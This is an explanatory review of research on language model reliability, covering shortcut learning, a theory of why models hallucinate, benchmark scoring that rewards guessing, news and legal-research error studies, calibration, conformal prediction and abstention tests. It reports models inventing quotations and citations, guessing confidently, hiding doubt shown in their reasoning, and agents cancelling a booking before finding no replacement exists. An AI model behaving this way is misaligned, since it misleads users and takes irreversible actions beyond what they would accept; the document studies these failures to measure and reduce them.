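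In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between sentence structure and subject area. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models, on facts about countries, film genres and other subjects, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The version with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern and 40% in a pattern taken from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern lowered the score only to 93%.

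This shows that a model can learn such a link, but it did so partly because Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording vague, which left the pattern as one of the few clues to which fact was wanted. When they filled the familiar pattern with random words, accuracy dropped to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the instructions, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% on familiar patterns and 48% on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so a model that is sensitive to wording for any other reason would also show a gap. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they cannot confirm that its training included these data. They tested no reasoning models.

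Other researchers alter benchmark questions so that the familiar answer is wrong. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and shows the model examples of the new rules. Even the strongest models tested sometimes gave the ordinary arithmetic answer, and weaker ones kept doing so after many examples. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrites questions about a text to contradict the originals. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model, repeated its original answer to 40% of the altered questions from one dataset, although it was allowed to say that it didn't know.

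Models may do worse on an altered question because it is harder. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) tested this explanation by altering school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Models did worse on the altered problems even when both versions needed the same number of steps, and they did worse on the most heavily altered three-step problems than on original seven-step problems.

Studies from 2026 still find the effect, though it is often modest. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the names and other details in a document with fictitious ones and asks questions that require reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the answer. On arithmetic questions, six of them lost between 4.7 and 7.2 points. The models may have remembered some of the original answers, which would have inflated their scores on the real documents and would account for part of this loss.

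*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) left the problems and answers of a graduate economics exam unchanged but added a misleading cue with no bearing on the solution. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, and by a similar amount in models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning tended to settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models wavered between answers.

Newer models have closed the gap only in some cases. When the fictitious details in *MemoReason* left the answer unchanged, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, so at least one model did no worse than on the real documents. The losses in the 2026 studies are also much smaller than BERT's drop from 84% to between 4% and 16%, although a loss of 12 points on an exam is still large for anyone who relies on the answers. The tests are too different to measure progress exactly, and HANS contains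 only pairs chosen to trigger or defeat a known shortcut.

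## Confident false statements

Language models state falsehoods even in reply to plain questions with none of the misleading clues that make shortcuts fail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would also have been a valid reply.

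Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked for OpenAI, argue that training a model to predict text produces confident false statements, and that the scores developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

### Why predicting text produces errors

False training data cause some errors, since a model trained on a myth may repeat it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would remain even if every training text were true. They show that a model that is bad at judging whether a statement is valid must also be bad at generating valid statements.

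Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the judging test consists of statements from the source of the training texts, which are all valid. The other half consists of false statements picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. Let err<sub>IIV</sub> (for "is it valid") be the share of the test that the model misjudges, and err the probability that it generates a false statement. Then

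err ≥ 2 · err<sub>IIV</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>IIV</sub>. If the model rejects valid statements, it has given them too little probability. Its probabilities must add up to one, so the missing probability has gone to other statements, mostly false ones unless the model generates the accepted statements too often.

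The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates statements it accepts and how often these occur in the source. Training to predict text tends to keep δ small, because if the model generated these statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are false. Every date is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the bound, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

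A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. But it would have a large δ if its training texts usually gave answers, and the bound would then be weak. The theorem therefore applies to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, as models roughly do after pretraining. It doesn't rule out removing the errors through later training.

### Facts that occur only once

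The size of err<sub>IIV</sub> depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn from examples, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model can only get them from texts that mention them. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99% for any method of training:

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − δ − *r*(*N*)

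Here sr, the singleton rate, is the share of the *N* training examples that answer a question no other example answers. The number *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *r*(*N*) shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. For birthdays, 2/*m* is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If 20% of the birthday facts in a large training set occur only once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

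The number of facts that occur only once in the training data indicates how many facts the data lack, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training data occur once, about 20% of further birthdays from the same source will be missing from the data. A network may well memorise a birthday that it meets once, but it can only guess when it answers a question about a missing one.

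The estimate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training texts mention them. Users will see fewer errors than estimated if they ask mainly about celebrities, and more if they research village councillors. Kalai and colleagues show that a training method can come close to this minimum error rate without distorting the frequencies, and they cite later experiments that largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training texts.

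Facts mentioned only once don't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, although CVs, publishers' pages and other papers mention most publications repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network may store such details less reliably than a database of titles. They also attribute miscounted letters to a poor fit between model and task, since networks process tokens rather than letters. The trigram model of the 1980s, which chose each word based on the previous two, is an extreme case of poor fit. It had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it was wrong at least half the time on a balanced set of such sentences.

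### How scoring rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to be helpful and truthful. They could also teach it to admit ignorance, but this can lower its benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it may still rate "I don't know" below a reply that contains factual errors.

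On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made 3.7 times as many errors.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. They choose a threshold *t* and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being correct can then expect a score of

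*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for answering at four levels of *p*. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Scoring rule | Penalty for an error | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 80% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| *t* = 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
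| *t* = 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| *t* = 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

No single threshold suits every purpose. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry may be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. When the instructions to both small models set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

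### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They tested a simple consistency check with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first one; otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

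| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same with the check | Score, penalty of 1 stated | The same with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check reduced Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but it also removed some right answers, so accuracy fell by ten points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check. Under the stated penalty, the check improved all four scores.

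Stating the rule also helped without the check. Scored with a penalty of 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 on plain questions to 0.18 when the question announced the penalty, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

When the stated penalty for errors was zero, abstaining would have been pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. They report small gains from this version of their method, such as from 71% to 73% for Gemini, but these don't show that the original check helps when errors aren't penalized.

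The four models generally abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. Without the check, however, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

### Whether changed scoring would be enough

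The mathematical argument is better supported than the claim about incentives. The review of benchmarks shows that most of them reward guessing, and the experiment shows which method would win under each scoring rule. Neither shows how a model would turn out if its developer had trained and selected it under penalty scoring. GPT-5-mini is also some evidence against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it declined 63% of the questions and was less accurate than its predecessor. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues say, while most major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Accuracy scoring probably slows progress but hasn't prevented it.

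OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is true, but a model that abstains more will usually also withhold some correct answers, as Gemini did with the consistency check. A model that knew more would have to abstain less often. OpenAI adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model, because some questions have no available answer. Scoring by accuracy would therefore still reward guessing, even for very capable models with web search.

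Penalty scoring can only work well if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The negative scores suggest that the four models often could not, so better methods for estimating confidence are also needed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which is that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so somebody has to choose a default for them. Kalai and colleagues' scheme also sorts each reply into correct, incorrect or abstaining, which suits a question about a birthday better than a request for a two-page briefing, where a single reply can contain correct, wrong and hedged claims.

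### Current rates on factual questions

Kalai and colleagues cite the system cards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in which the developers report their tests of the models, as evidence that hallucination has become less common. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models independently with its benchmark AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience*, the firm describes the original version as 6,000 questions that a language model generated from academic and industry sources.

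The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, rather than the share of all its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a hallucination rate of 80%. Another that gets 30 right, gets 14 wrong and declines 56 has a rate of 20%, although it made nearly twice as many false statements.

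In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Carbon led with 54, and Fable 5.1 was third with 46. The estimates that follow assume that the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or about 69% of those it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Carbon was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Argon was not among the top three by net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would choose Fable 5.1, and one who can't check the answers would choose Carbon or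 Argon.

The best results have improved quickly. Only four of 40 models had a net score above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the spring of 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable. The change should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, because the rate doesn't count questions that a model answers correctly. But a model can lower its rate just by declining to answer more often.

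Scoring has also begun to change. According to Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model scores, Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its general index of model ability, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Wild guesses on these questions no longer help a model's score. If a model is right on 60% of them and wrong on 10%, a further guess would raise the index on average only if its chance of being right exceeded about 65%.

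### Answers about the news

Benchmark questions have short, fixed answers, but people also ask chatbots about events that are still unfolding. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to the same 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

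The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure includes missing context and opinions presented as fact, so it is not the share of false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as a cited page that did not support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, which raised the average considerably. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, appeared in 20% of answers, and the rate was similar for all four assistants.

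Many errors were outdated facts. In late May 2025, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, weeks after his death. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The argument about rare facts doesn't explain this error, because "Francis is pope" must have occurred very often in the training data, and it was true when people wrote it. The mistake comes from distribution shift, and an old fact may be harder to displace the more often the training data repeats it.

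Other answers contained invented quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. Perplexity's answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third that differed from the published wording.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including those that individual broadcasters had added. The EBU report also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In those tests, chatbots failed to respond to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later, after they had begun to search the web.

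The study's design limits what we can conclude about the average user. Each prompt included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. Journalists also judged how the assistants had treated their own employer's work. The models are now more than a year old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers.

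Later tests produced differing results. A May 2026 study by the start-up Forum AI, reported in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so part of this figure may reflect the grader's mistakes. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by other countries, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after Full Fact had published articles about them. The three tests used different questions, and a chatbot that recognises a well-known propaganda story may still get the details of a local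 election wrong.

### Giving the model documents

When a model makes errors because its training data lack a fact, developers can supply the fact with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program first selects documents that resemble the question, often by comparing vectors. The language model then receives the documents and the question, and writes an answer from them. If a user asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can take the year from the case record in its input instead of guessing. Developers can also update the documents without retraining the network.

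In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this fix in legal research, where the companies LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had claimed that it avoids or nearly eliminates hallucination. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick questions to suit a conclusion. Lawyers need both a correct answer and a source that supports it, so the researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

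Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller collection, hallucinated on more than one question in six. It gave incomplete answers to 62% and accurate ones to 19%, so about half of its complete answers were hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer contains more claims that can be wrong.

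All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. The comparison may overstate their advantage, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which should increase guessing according to Kalai and colleagues' argument. Magesh and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the results seem to concern older versions of the products. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about the tools on sale today, but the reasons for the errors are not limited to those versions.

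Some errors begin with the search. A program that looks for similar wording may return a decision from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since overruled. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. It retrieved a real case with "Luther" in its name and presented it as his work.

In other cases, the tool had the right document but misstated its contents. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held, and in another answer it presented a defendant's argument as the court's ruling. A model may also follow a general rule that was common in its training data even when the retrieved text describes an exception.

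Retrieval prevents some of the crudest errors. A tool that links each citation to a database is less likely to cite a case that doesn't exist, a mistake for which courts have reprimanded several lawyers. But the errors that remain can be harder to spot. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on unauthorised camping on state land as current law, and linked to the Missouri Supreme Court decision that had struck it down.

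## Stated confidence and declining to answer

The errors that remain after retrieval look much like correct answers. A lawyer who uses one of these tools could check every reply, but a reliable confidence score on each would save her time by letting her check only the doubtful ones. The system could also decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when the score is low.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

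A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(*ŷ* = *y* | *p̂* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* from 0 to 1,

where *ŷ* is the label it chooses, *y* the correct label and *p̂* its confidence. A finite test contains too few answers at each exact value of *p* to check this directly. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 80% and 90%, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

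ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| / *n*) · |acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|

Here *B*<sub>*m*</sub> is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. If large miscalibration in even one bin could be dangerous, a tester can report the largest gap instead, which is 15 points here.

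Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A likely reason is that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probability of the correct label from 0.95 towards 1. In one image network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training in which the loss on those images rose because the network's probabilities became less accurate.

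Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence without retraining. It divides the classifier's raw score *z*<sub>*c*</sub> for each label *c* by the same number *T* before the softmax function is applied:

*p*<sub>*c*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*c*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>/*T*)

With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. A *T* of 2 changes them to 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so the classifier chooses the same label and its accuracy does not change. The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues compared this method with more complex ones, including histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. The table shows the ECE on their four text datasets.

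| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 News (articles in 20 categories) | 8.0% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Reuters (articles in 8 categories) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Film reviews, two labels | 6.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Binning does about as well on text, but it can change which label comes first and so reduce accuracy.

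### Calibration and discrimination

A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero. Its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check, because they are all the same. That requires discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model that always reports 80% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random scores.

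The opposite case is a model that reports 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A developer can fix its calibration by relabelling the scores, but relabelling can't separate answers that all have the same score. Temperature scaling doesn't help with discrimination either. With two labels, it doesn't change how texts rank by confidence.

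Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, therefore measured the two properties separately for eight kinds of network. They measured discrimination by the rank correlation between a network's uncertainty about a text and its loss on that text. The correlation is 1 if the network is always more uncertain where its loss is higher.

### Where a confidence score comes from

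For a classifier, the probability of the chosen label can serve as the score. A generated answer has a probability for each token, and these can be multiplied together. The product falls with every added token, which makes longer answers look less certain, so developers often use the average per token instead. A model may also divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1954", "in 1954" and "The court decided the case in 1954", which makes each one look uncertain.

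The user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This can be done with any chatbot, even one whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities inside the network. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such statements performed poorly or did not generalise well, and another in which fine-tuning improved them.

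Semantic entropy, a third kind of score, measures how far sampled answers agree in meaning. The program asks the same question perhaps ten times, with random draws. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if an entailment classifier finds that each follows from the other. If *p*(*g*) is the share of answers in group *g*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *p*(*g*) log *p*(*g*).

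Suppose the ten answers consist of five different sentences, each generated twice. If all five give the year as 1954, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If they give five different years, there are five groups and the entropy is log 5, or about 1.6. Entropy calculated from the wording alone would be about 1.6 in both cases.

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA is a coarse version of this method that compares only two answers. Their results imply that Gemini 3 Pro was right about 87% of the time when its two answers agreed, and that only about a third of the answers the check withheld were right.

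Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. An outdated fact, such as the name of the previous pope, may appear in all ten samples, and the semantic entropy will then be zero. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. An entailment classifier that relies on word overlap, as BERT did on the HANS test, will group some answers wrongly.

Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, trained a separate model to predict a language model's confidence in its answer from only the question and the answer, so the method can be used with commercial models whose workings are hidden.

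A model's low confidence can come from ambiguity as well as from a lack of knowledge. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish uncertainty in the data, which includes ambiguity, from uncertainty in the model, which more training data can reduce. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier give an example of ambiguity from 1877, when the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli described *canali* on Mars. Translators wrote "canals", but the Italian word can also mean natural channels. A good translation program might have low confidence in either word because the sentence doesn't show which is meant. It should then ask what the writer meant, whereas a program that wasn't trained on the word needs a dictionary.

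### Answering only the most confident questions

In selective answering, a system answers a question when its confidence is above a threshold and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right, which means 200 errors. If it answers only the 600 questions with the highest confidence and gets 95% of those right, it makes 30 errors, and the other 400 questions go to a person.

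Of those 400 questions, the system would have answered 170 wrongly and 230 correctly. The person therefore handles about 2.4 questions for each error avoided, and more than half of the work goes to questions the system would have answered correctly. The benefit depends on discrimination. If the system had reported 80% confidence for every question, any 600 questions would have contained about 120 errors, and passing on the other 400 would not have made the answered ones more accurate.

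A developer can choose the threshold by counting errors on labelled examples, so the scores need not be calibrated. Calibration matters more when a user has to interpret a single score, or when errors do more harm on some questions than on others. A user who wants an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right needs answers scored at 90% to be right about 90% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

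Conformal prediction turns labelled examples and any confidence score into a guarantee. Instead of a single label, the system outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. With 100 examples and a target of 90%, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer takes 100 labelled texts that played no part in training.
2. For each text, a program calculates one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
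3. The program sorts the 100 scores and takes the 91st smallest as the threshold. The position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up.
4. For a new text, the program outputs every label for which one minus the probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the 91st score is 0.75, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 25%. A review whose labels have probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3% gets one label, while a review with 55%, 35% and 10% gets two. A firm could pass the second review to a person.

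The guarantee holds because, if the new text comes from the same source as the 100 examples, its score with the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the scores are ranked. The set contains the correct label if that score is among the 91 smallest, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. This is true for any classifier, although a poor one produces larger sets.

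It does require one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order of the 101 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The assumption may fail if a firm sets its threshold with last year's letters and applies it to this year's.

The 90% is also an average over texts. If a firm receives 900 letters in English and 100 in Portuguese, the sets could contain the right label for 95% of the English letters and only 50% of the Portuguese ones, and the overall figure would still be 90.5%. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the texts that get a single label, so a firm that acts on only those must measure their accuracy separately. The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of examples used to choose the threshold. With 100 independent examples, the true rate for a given threshold has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

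Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier formed, for each prediction, a set of the most probable labels that together had at least 95% of the probability. This is simpler than conformal prediction but lacks its guarantee. The sets nearly always contained the correct label, but for many of the older LSTM networks this was only because the sets included many labels.

Free text needs a different procedure, because nobody can list every possible answer. Ulmer's 2024 thesis applies conformal prediction to one token at a time, so that the model draws its next token from a set built to contain the actual continuation. Because each token depends on those before it, he uses a variant that doesn't assume the data are exchangeable and relies on the calibration examples most similar to the current text. His sets were smaller than those of other methods and covered the actual continuation better. This helps the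 model write fluently, but a likely next token can still be part of a false sentence.

Another adaptation, conformal abstention, uses the calibration step to set when the program should answer. The program samples several answers to a question and declines to answer if they agree too little, with the required level of agreement chosen using labelled questions. This guarantees a limit on the rate of false answers, but the guarantee still depends on new questions resembling the labelled ones.

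### Unfamiliar text and preference training

Confidence scores are least dependable when the input differs from the training data, which is also when users most need them. *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets* (Shao, Yang and Ren, 2020) applied temperature scaling to a classifier and tested it on images that differed from its training data. Many of its wrong answers still had high confidence. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs, so it cannot lower the confidence of wrong answers without also lowering that of right ones.

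One proposed method adds an extra label meaning "misclassified". A small second network learns to give this label a high probability when the main classifier is wrong, and the program lowers its stated confidence accordingly. The method gave a lower calibration error than earlier corrections on both images and documents. But it needs labelled examples from the new source, and a firm may not have any when customers first write about a new product.

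Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier tested whether networks are less certain about unfamiliar kinds of text. For example, they trained networks on Danish news and compared their uncertainty on other news with their uncertainty on tweets. Only the networks based on BERT were visibly better than chance at being less certain about the tweets. Across the three languages they studied, the quality of the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text sometimes declined as the training set grew.

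Preference training could also make scores less dependable. In this stage, people or models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Preference training doesn't have this property, so if raters prefer firm answers to hedged ones, it makes firm answers more probable whether or not they are true.

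Kirichenko and colleagues provide related evidence, although they measured abstention rather than calibration. They tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, where it dropped sharply during fine-tuning. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention. Preference training therefore did not generally harm abstention in this series, and rewarding correct answers seems more likely to cause harm.

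### Tests on questions without a good answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary information. For example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model can pass by asking for the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

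Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models fine-tuned to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics, where they often invented the missing information. Allowing one of them to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or declined.

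The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. The network may therefore already contain the information it needs to abstain. In the AbstentionBench tests, instructions on when to abstain raised recall without causing much needless abstention. These results come from models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation, and the language model that graded the replies agreed with human graders only 88% of the time.

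Newer models have been tested with a better design, in which each question comes in two versions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a failing tool. A model has to act in one version and decline or ask for clarification in the other. It passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choice can't exceed 25%.

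The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Failing to act when action was right also lowered the pass rate, so Gemini didn't necessarily go ahead wrongly in all the pairs it failed. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. Some agents abstained too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then reported that no suitable seat was available. A confidence score on the final message would come too late to help this traveller.

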